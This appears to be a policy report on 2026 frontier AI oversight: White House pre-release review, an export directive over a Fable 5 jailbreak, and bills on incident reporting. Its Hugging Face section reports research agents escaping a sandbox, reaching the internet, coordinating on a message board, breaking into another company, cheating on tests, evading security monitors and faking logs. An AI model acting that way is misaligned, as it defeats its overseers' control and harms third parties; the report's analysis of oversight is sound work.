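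People disagree about how voluntary these arrangements are. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that, according to CNBC's sources, OpenAI and Anthropic now needed government approval for their lists of early partners. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an administration official's reply that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be accurate, because a company may be legally free to refuse a request and still comply, especially if the government has recently used export controls against a competitor.

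By September OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review. Altman called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI began rolling the model out on 3 September, so a full 30 days of government access before the rollout would have begun on 4 August, the day officials presented the framework. Neither OpenAI nor the government has to say how long the review took or what it found, so customers can learn almost nothing about the model's safety from Altman's comment.

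### The UK waits its turn

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI, the UK's testing institute, until the US had tested them. A senior official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first and that this was its policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

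Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AISI, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations. But AISI tested Astra before its release, so a US review need not prevent a British one. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, reported the Astra testing in a letter to a parliamentary committee, which is quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

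The timing is still awkward, because a US review that takes the full 30 days would end on the day the developer plans to give trusted partners access. AISI would then have to test the model at the same time as those partners, unless the developer submitted it to the US earlier or delayed the launch. The public could also get less information, because AISI has published results for models such as Mythos Preview, whereas the US government does not have to publish its own.

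### Fable 5: a check after launch

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received an export-control directive to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, as VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* explains.

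The directive gave no details of the government's concern, but Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The company said the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that withdrawing every model with such a narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

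On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence for the models, ending an 18-day standoff, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported. Customers began to regain access on 1 July.

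Earlier access would not necessarily have prevented this. The US government, AISI and others had already spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. People keep finding new ways to attack a model after its release, so a government may need some power to act then. But using that power can be very disruptive, because Fable had reached hundreds of millions of people by 12 June, according to Anthropic.

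It also worked only because Anthropic hosted the models. A check before release therefore matters more for open models, which the framework reportedly leaves out.

### The argument over secrecy

A Semafor columnist argues that the review is useful mainly because it gives the government a head start. If officials know that a new model can find a certain kind of software flaw, they can begin fixing their own systems before attackers get similar tools. They don't need to certify the model as safe to do this, which the columnist doubts anyone can do, and they have good reason to keep the findings private. A review without a veto also causes less delay than a licence.

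Critics object that both the rules and the findings are secret. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Officials had shown it to selected large companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. A company outside that group might choose not to apply because it doesn't know what it would be agreeing to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", according to Semafor.

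The case for secrecy is much stronger for the cyber tests than for the procedure. Attackers could learn from the tests, and developers could train models to pass them. Neither group would gain much from knowing how a company applies, how long officials have or what happens when they find a problem.

In *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), the think tank Third Way instead proposes a compulsory review that would keep every frontier model from the US public until an independent evaluation had found it safe to release. The Fable 5 directive came after another company reported a jailbreak to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton considers this evidence that the current system depends too much on companies' relationships with the White House.

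Sexton suggests that the evaluator could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests models that developers submit voluntarily. It would need at least $100 million a year, compared with $15 million now. The other option is private auditors, which are included in bills that would also let the government issue emergency orders. Sexton acknowledges that a government agency might be slow or open to political pressure, and that auditors paid by developers might approve too much. He wants any decision to block a model to be temporary and reversible as far as possible.

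Third Way's plan would give the public more assurance than the June order, because a company couldn't skip the review and officials would have to explain their decisions as far as practicable. But the decision to approve or block a model would still come before public release. Sexton also wants evaluations throughout development, which could cover models used only in-house, but he doesn't say when they should start.

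### The September accord

Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They promised internal controls during both training and deployment, checked by independent auditors and board committees, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Unlike the 30-day review, these commitments can apply to a model with no planned release. The accord has no penalties and no supervising agency, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*.

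At a later meeting, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord doesn't settle when the government may step in after a launch, which was the question Fable 5 raised. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* supports the voluntary approach but criticises this omission, because companies still don't know what would justify an intervention or which powers the government might use.

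## The Hugging Face attack by an unreleased model, and the bills in Congress

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself, for example by writing and running code.) A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release did most of the damage. The voluntary federal review of June 2026 would never have covered this model. California officials said OpenAI did not have to report the attack, and the EU's reporting duty probably didn't apply either. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would treat such models differently.

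### From a note in May to an attack in July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May and June, when the company was training several new research models with reinforcement learning. In many of the training environments, agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another, but some found ways to do both.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
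|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage and later rebuilds the service |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board |
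| 11–12 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

An internal team had seen some of this behaviour in late May, but the managers who handled the July outage did not know how much it mattered. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

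The attack took place during an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve an answer. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents stuck on those tasks began looking for the answers elsewhere. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but kept going because they had read that the scoring software would also check their method. OpenAI's version did not check it, so much of the attack could not have raised their scores.

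About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, TNW reports. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, inside OpenAI. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part, copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

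In July OpenAI called the main model a "pre-release model", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In August the company described it as an internal research model that it had never intended to release. The difference matters legally because many reporting duties begin at launch, and a pure research model is never launched.

Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Google has disclosed a test breach.

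### California's definition of a critical safety incident

SB 53's 15-day reporting duty starts when a developer discovers a "critical safety incident", even if nobody outside the company has used the model. The statute's definition, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, has four branches:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if this "results in death or bodily injury". Nobody has reported an injury, so this branch doesn't apply.
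- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." A cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight" is one of the events that can create such a risk, so the attack was of the right kind. It was far too small, though. The harm would have to exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury." OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense, but again they injured nobody.
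- Deception, where a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

Only the deception branch can apply before anyone has suffered harm. Soon after the disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that branch's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a LawAI commentary, and doubted that the attack met all of them.

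They thought the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, without hiding what they did. Later evidence makes that harder to argue. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission. They found that agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local.

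KQED reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that seems too broad. The exclusion appears only in the deception branch, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, such as telling a model to hide its work from a monitor to see whether it can. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena also think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because nobody designed the test to produce an attack on a real company.

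The hardest condition is the one about catastrophic risk. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases that risk a little, and Arnold and Llerena considered this attack a long way from mass casualties. But OpenAI itself described the attack as a "warning shot" and as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", which a prosecutor could reasonably quote back to the company. Most lawyers would probably tell a client that the result is uncertain, and a company in that position has little reason to volunteer a report.

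At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He spoke without most of the evidence about deception, because OpenAI and the outside investigators did not publish their findings until 26 August. Arnold and Llerena object that under SB 53 someone has to establish that a model deceived its developer before a report is due, even though a government needs the report to find that out.

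Even a compulsory report might have included little detail. According to Counsel Stack, the state's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed far more than that.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect in 2027. SB 53's other duties, such as following a published safety framework, don't depend on this definition. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack.

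### Serious incidents under EU law

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. TNW points out that OpenAI never placed its research model on the market, so this duty may not have applied. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank CEP, also cites the exemption for pre-market testing in Article 2(8).

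Apollo Research's broader reading, under which staff use can start the duties, would not obviously change this, because OpenAI was training and testing the model and its staff were not necessarily using it for their work. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. But OpenAI had planned a sealed test, so a court might not treat the escape as real-world testing.

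GPT-5.6 Sol is a better candidate. If OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market by July, the duty applied to that model, and the remaining question is whether its part in the attack was serious enough. The Act defines a serious incident by four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
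- serious harm to property or the environment.

Copying test data into a public dataset does not easily fit any of these. It might count as a breach of fundamental rights if the data included personal information about Europeans, but nothing published suggests that it did. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't help, because it covers only high-risk AI systems, not the duty for model providers (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*).

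The Code of Practice fits a cyberattack better. OpenAI has signed it, and it sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A report must also include an analysis of the root cause, the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and related near misses, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Officials would have learned much more from such a report than from California's short statement. But OpenAI could still argue that the Code doesn't cover a model it never meant to sell.

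OpenAI did file an EU report about a separate case, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki in May. Nobody has explained which obligation OpenAI was meeting. It may have decided that reporting was safer than disputing whether it had to.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, U.S. Congress, 2026) would require some companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems, cut off users and report dangerous incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it after OpenAI's disclosure. But the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so it is very unlikely that the drafters had that attack in mind.

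The bill applies to a "covered entity," a company that operates a covered technology, makes that technology available to third parties through an API or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million.

Whether the bill covers OpenAI's research model depends on what "such technology" means. If it means one particular system, the bill doesn't cover the research model, because OpenAI never offered it to anyone. If it means expensive AI systems in general, OpenAI qualifies because of the models it sells, and its duties extend to its unreleased models too.

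The general reading makes more sense. Under the narrow one, a model released in 2026 could not be covered before 2027, since it would have earned nothing in 2025. But the sponsors could settle the matter by adding one sentence saying that a covered company's duties extend to systems it has not released. The bill would still not cover a company that develops powerful models but sells none, on either reading.

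The bill defines an incident more broadly than California does. Its definition includes a system hiding its actions from a monitor, interfering with an instruction to shut down, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, even if no one is injured. Agents that abandoned their assigned tasks, evaded OpenAI's monitoring and broke into another company would seem to meet at least two of these criteria.

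However, the bill counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The test could reasonably be said to have stopped being red-teaming once agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers, because the bill says red-teaming must take place in a "controlled environment" and OpenAI no longer controlled the environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or say that it must be controlled, so OpenAI could rely on those words with a fair chance of success.

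The bill might have covered the warnings better than the attack. OpenAI says the first unauthorised messages and internet access happened during training runs, and it is not clear that training counts as testing. In May, an agent got round a restriction to reach the internet, and it may have been pursuing an unintended goal outside any test. If so, the bill would have required the company to report this within 15 days of learning of it.

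A better exclusion would cover only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. Developers could then provoke a model into hiding its work or resisting shutdown without filing a report each time, but they would have to file one if the model escaped that environment. The Department of Homeland Security could not make this change itself, because the bill lets it update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule, but not the definition of an incident.

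### Reports under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, is much closer to the state laws. Its main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill uses California's definition of "deploy" and requires a similar transparency report for deployed models, so OpenAI's unreleased research model would never have needed one.

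Under the bill, a developer that gives a model to outsiders under confidentiality obligations for security reasons can postpone the public report until a wider deployment. But it must send the report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by the day the confidential access begins. Under this rule, the government would have received a report on Mythos Preview in April 2026 even if Anthropic had told the public nothing.

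Other duties begin earlier or have no connection with release:

| Duty | Who has it | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Register with the Commerce Department | Large developers | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Becoming a large developer, with at least 90 days to comply |
| Summarise assessments of risk from internal use | Large developers | The calendar, normally every three months |
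| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Having facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Hire a licensed verification organisation | Very large developers | Becoming one, once a licensed organisation is available |

Under the federal test, a company would count as a large developer if it has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. California's test uses only revenue, with a threshold of $500 million a year. The federal test would therefore cover a company that spends heavily on research before it has much to sell, but a start-up with billions in funding and no revenue would still fall into the lowest tier.

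The bill's most important change for unreleased models is to the definition of a critical safety incident. The new definition keeps California's four categories but no longer requires death or injury for stolen weights or "loss of control". The exclusion for evaluations still applies only to deception. The Hugging Face attack would therefore probably have been reportable as a loss of control, even though it began in a test of a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

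The bill also shortens the deadline to 72 hours, but the effect depends on when a company is considered to have discovered the incident. The table compares the date an agent first reached the internet with the date OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. Each rule is assumed to have covered the event, though this is doubtful for all but the last.

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due if counted from 26 May | Report due if counted from 20 July |
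|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 10 June | 4 August |
| EU Code of Practice, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 31 May | 25 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | 10 June | 4 August |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | 29 May | 23 July |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any report in the last column would have arrived. A report counted from late May would have reached officials at least a month before the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether anyone would have acted on it, since OpenAI's own staff saw the same events and did not realise how serious they were.

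The FRONTIER Act makes it harder for a company to wait until it has finished investigating, because the 72 hours begin when the company "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. But the bill doesn't specify whether one research team's knowledge counts as the company's, and it doesn't define "loss of control". Congress could add the Kill Switch Act's definition to the FRONTIER Act, without the exclusion for structured testing.

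The bill would also require very large developers to have an independent verification organisation, licensed by the government, assess their safety measures at least every six months. The assessments would cover internal use, and the organisation would have access to unredacted records and staff. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident. In the Hugging Face case, the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, agreed with OpenAI to examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and not to assess the company's security failures or its response, according to Mission Local. An assessor under the bill could also examine events in May.

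### Emergency orders

Both bills would let the government stop a model, but for different reasons. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to cut off users, stop running the system or shut it down, but only after determining that a covered incident has occurred. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to comply in the meantime. The penalty for defying an order could reach $20 million a day.

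An order like this could limit the damage from an ongoing incident but could not prevent the first one. It also depends on officials learning about the incident quickly, but in July neither OpenAI nor the government knew whose agents were inside Hugging Face until after Hugging Face had shut them out.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce act before any harm occurs, by suspending or restricting a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is the only provision in either bill that could clearly stop a training run, and it could have applied to OpenAI's research model in June.

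The bill's standard of "imminent catastrophic risk" may be easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. So the Secretary could argue that the *risk* is present today, even if the harm is not close. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Congress should probably clarify which reading it intends, because the broad one would let the Secretary stop almost any model with advanced hacking skills.

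The procedure puts some limits on this power. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, although the Secretary can renew a final order by making a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. It can also demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

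The summary says this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done with Fable 5 in June. It would have to give its reasons in writing and act within a time limit. Officials might still avoid these requirements by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as ordinary export policy. The rule would also overlap awkwardly with the Kill Switch Act, which gives a similar power to another department. If Congress passed both, it would have to say which one applies when an incident also creates an imminent risk.

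### A custody test and a court order

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an older proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI and forbid developers to deploy a system unless they take part. It defines deployment as giving access to the system outside the developer's custody.

Custody is reasonably clear when a company publishes a model's weights or installs them on a customer's machines. It is less clear for an API, because the model never leaves the developer's servers. The sponsors presumably want to cover API customers, since most people use frontier models through an API or a hosted application. A definition based on who can use the model would make that coverage clearer.

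OpenAI's research model stayed in the company's custody throughout, even while its agents ran commands on other companies' machines. The agents gained access to Hugging Face on their own, but OpenAI had not given Hugging Face access to the model, so the ban on deployment would not have applied.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would let a court block a model's release or use. If "use" includes internal use, a court could act even when only the developer's staff work with the model. It is less clear whether the word covers training or evaluation, the stages that mattered at OpenAI.

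A judge is less likely than a cabinet secretary to act for political reasons, and the developer can answer the evidence before it loses the model. But whoever brings the case needs to know what the model has done, so a court's power over an unreleased model is of little use without a duty to report incidents. Courts can also be slow. According to TNW, the agents did much of their damage at Hugging Face within 13 hours, which is not enough time to prepare a case.

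### Objections and prospects

Developers have a fair objection to reporting every loss of control. Models often cheat on tests, mostly in trivial ways such as finding the answers on a public website. If companies had to report each case, they could spend their time filing reports, and officials would struggle to find the important ones. A spokesperson for California's emergency office similarly defended SB 53 by saying that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

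Arnold and Llerena would deal with this by asking what the government could learn from a report. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced skill in hacking or biology, and failures of safeguards would qualify. Loss of control or deception would also be enough to require a report, but an incident could qualify without either. For most incidents, a company could send a short notice first and the details later, or combine minor events in a periodic report. The periodic report would then cover an agent that finds an answer in an old file, but the company would have to send a separate notice if an agent reached the open internet from a sealed environment.

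They also warn against rules that discourage testing. A company that has to report what its risk assessments find, but doesn't have to carry any out, has a reason to test less. The Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing is presumably meant to avoid this problem. A minimum set of compulsory tests would be better, because the company could not reduce its reporting by looking less carefully.

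Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack if Governor Newsom had signed it. That is plausible, since the bill also required reports of some incidents that increased the risk of severe harm without causing any. But lawyers would still have argued about how much this attack increased that risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode claims more cautiously that work on compulsory audits would have started sooner under the bill. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 and now say that SB 53 should be stronger.

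Representative Ro Khanna, who also opposed SB 1047, doesn't regret opposing it and prefers federal regulation. He wants an institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the attack. OpenAI found in its investigation that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, which gives his view some support. A duty that began with reinforcement learning would have applied in May, but regulators would need to distinguish a frontier run from the many small experiments that use the same method.

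The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers in the areas it covers, such as incident reporting and audits. The fiercest dispute over the bill is about this provision rather than when the bill's duties begin. Trahan's office says the provision is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but the word "new" could also be read to leave existing duties in place. Supporters want a single national standard. More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress in June to remove a similar provision from an earlier draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They argued that states need to be able to act while AI is advancing quickly.

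For unreleased models, states would lose the power to correct a weak federal definition, and in return the whole country would get incident reports that do not depend on injuries. State attorneys general could still choose to receive those reports and could sue over violations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation considered the July bill better than the draft but still in need of major changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

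In August, Lieu said Congress had to pass the Kill Switch Act before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). On 1 September, Trahan was still asking the House Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the FRONTIER Act (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). She called the government's existing approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt".

The November midterm elections tightened the timetable. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Before the elections, Axios expected that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own AI framework instead of Trahan's agreement with Obernolte. The drafters of a new bill could decide whether an agent that escapes from a test still counts as being tested.

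## The triggers compared on one model's timeline

A new bill in Congress could start its duties at any one or more of the events that earlier rules have used. The timeline below compares these events for a hypothetical model, using invented dates in a non-leap year. The model's developer already sells frontier models.

| Event | Date | Days from first staff use | Days from release | A rule that uses it |
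|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers approve the specification | 15 January | 176 before | 243 before | EU notice, if the company then knows the model will pass 10^25 operations |
| A customer signs a contract for the model | 1 February | 159 before | 226 before | Patent on-sale rule, if the model is ready |
| Training starts | 1 March | 131 before | 198 before | SB 1047's early duties (vetoed) |
| Training passes 10^26 operations | 15 May | 56 before | 123 before | Biden's order, read literally (rescinded) |
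| Training ends | 30 June | 10 before | 77 before | None of the main rules |
| Staff begin using the model | 10 July | 0 | 67 before | New York's December 2025 text (replaced) |
| Evaluation ends | 20 August | 41 after | 26 before | None of the main rules |
| Partners get access | 1 September | 53 after | 14 before | California's transparency report, if the partners do real work with the model |
| Release | 15 September | 67 after | 0 | The same report, if the partners only tested it |

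A duty triggered by release begins 67 days after staff start using the model. For the first 41 of those days, the company has not finished its own tests.

The patent on-sale rule needs both an offer and readiness, so a duty modelled on it would begin on the later of the two dates. The contract fixes the offer at 1 February, but there are three possible answers for readiness:

- If the approved specification counts, the duty begins on 1 February.
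- If the developer needs a trained model, it begins on 30 June.
- If the developer needs a tested model, it begins on 20 August.

The triggers give dates up to 200 days apart, and under the last one the duty begins after staff have started using the model. Under patent law, the date would probably be 1 February for a proven recipe, because Pfaff's socket counted as ready for patenting before anyone had built it. The August date makes sense only if the law defines the model by what it can do.

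### Scoring the triggers

A good trigger comes before the harm but after the developer has the information it needs to comply. It is also visible to outsiders and hard to avoid. The scores below are rough judgements, and careful drafting could raise some of them.

| Trigger | Before the harm | Visible | Hard to avoid | Enough information | How a developer could avoid or postpone it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
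| Specification | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Keep the plan in draft |
| Contract | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Sign a non-binding letter first |
| Start of training | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Call the first weeks an experiment |
| 10^26 operations | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Leave some of the computation out of the count |
| End of training | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Keep adjusting the model |
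| First staff use | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Call the use testing |
| End of evaluation | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Add more tests |
| Partner access | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Call the pilot an evaluation |
| Release | Poor | Good | Fair | Good | Call the product a beta, or never release it |

No trigger does well on all four tests. The early ones come before most of the harm, but also before the developer knows much about the model. First use by staff gets only "fair" for timing because a model can do damage before then, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The start of training is hard to avoid as a trigger because a developer can't get the model without training it.

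### How much time each tactic gains

If regulators let the developer call its partners' access an evaluation, California's transparency report is due on 15 September instead of 1 September. That two-week delay may not matter much, but a company could run such a pilot for a year. The developer could also delay a duty based on staff use by 41 days if it said that staff were only testing the model until 20 August. A stricter exception for testing could depend on what happens to the output. If the company puts code written by the model into its products, its staff are using the model, even if they are also testing it.

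Another tactic is to release the model as a beta, a version the company calls unfinished. Google kept that label on Gmail for five years. A developer that opened its model to everyone on 15 September as a beta could indefinitely postpone a duty tied to a "final" release. The label would not help in California, where outside access counts whether or not the product is finished.

Extending evaluation can postpone a duty until after release. Suppose a rule required results within 15 days of the end of testing, which is 4 September on this timeline. If the team added four weeks of tests, the results would not be due until 2 October, more than two weeks after release.

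In their Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) share Arnold and Llerena's concern that a duty tied to test results can discourage testing.

After release, the developer can improve the model in small steps. If each weekly update raises a capability score by 2%, no single update looks important, but after 26 weeks the score is 67% higher. To catch the total gain, a rule can require each version to be compared with the last one the developer reported, not with the previous week's.

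The date of the compute trigger depends on what counts as training. At a steady speed, this run uses about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in total. Suppose the company also used 2 × 10^25 operations to generate synthetic training data, which is text that another model writes. If the law counts those operations, the model passes 10^26 on 30 April instead of 15 May. Ball and Ramakrishnan list whether to count synthetic data among the questions a compute rule must settle, along with whether to count work repeated after a crash and techniques that turn out not to help.

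*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting repeated work and discarded branches of training, because developers could otherwise leave out large parts of development. Here, the company would have to exclude about 38% of its operations to stay below the threshold.

A company can also build a highly capable model that really is below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four methods identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of computation when the model answers. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing compute-threshold regime attaches an obligation to the computation a model uses to answer. The EU's Code of Practice partly fills this gap, but only for models already within its scope.

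### Several triggers for several duties

Lawmakers can choose different events to trigger different duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends choosing a threshold that fits the aim of the regulation, and the same reasoning applies to triggers. For example, an early event can start a duty to notify, and a later one can start a duty to report test results.

Kwon and Casper suggest adding triggers that apply after a model's first use. A company would have to reassess a model when tests showed a new ability, such as sophisticated deception, when staff gave it a new high-stakes task, or when incident reports showed a worrying pattern. Suppose that on 5 August staff let the invented model start training runs by itself. That would require a new assessment 41 days before release, although the model had not changed.

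They acknowledge that companies could train models to pass the tests that trigger a duty, and that officials would have to keep the criteria up to date. Each additional trigger also needs its own definition, which the company's lawyers can dispute. A developer with five models in progress and nine triggers for each would have 45 dates to track, and a small regulator would struggle to check them.

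Kwon and Casper also discuss continuous oversight, under which the company logs every modification, evaluation and incident, and inspectors visit periodically. A log would help with gradual change, because inspectors could see how 20 small updates had added up. But it costs the company more, and the inspectors need enough expertise to understand the log.

Kwon and Casper's options for enforcement include fines that rise with revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent an internal model, and blocking a company's releases until it shows that it followed the rules for internal use. Under the last option, the developer in the example could not release the model on 15 September without showing that it had complied since 10 July. Release would then be a useful point at which to check compliance with earlier duties, but a company would have no reason to comply for a model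 it never meant to sell. Kwon and Casper add that enforcement depends on detecting violations, and that employees may be the only reliable source of information about them.

### Reports by the calendar

A calendar report is due whether or not anything has happened to the model. If the developer in this example reports at the end of each quarter, its first report covering staff use is due on 30 September. By then staff have had the model for 82 days and the public for 15. The company can't postpone the report by changing a label, but a quarterly schedule can still take effect later than a release trigger.

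Charnock and colleagues consider fixed dates easier to enforce and verify. Reports triggered by a significant change would be more informative, but they would take more work and depend on the company to notice the change. They therefore propose a report after any significant change in how a company uses its internal models, or after 90 days, whichever comes first. If staff first using the model counts as a significant change, the developer has to report in July.

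To define "significant", the paper cites a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that a company update its report when a change invalidates its published safety case. The update would be longer if the risk had risen a lot, and could otherwise mostly confirm the previous report. Charnock and colleagues would also require companies to report new uses in sensitive work such as AI research, even if the old safety case still held.

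They prefer a separate periodic report to a section in a system card, because a card covers one released model and can miss internal work that did not contribute to that model. They acknowledge that significant changes may happen so often that companies rush the reports.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the duties depend mainly on the developer. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. If the invented developer spends that much every year, the law would already cover it on 15 January, regardless of what happens later in the model's development.

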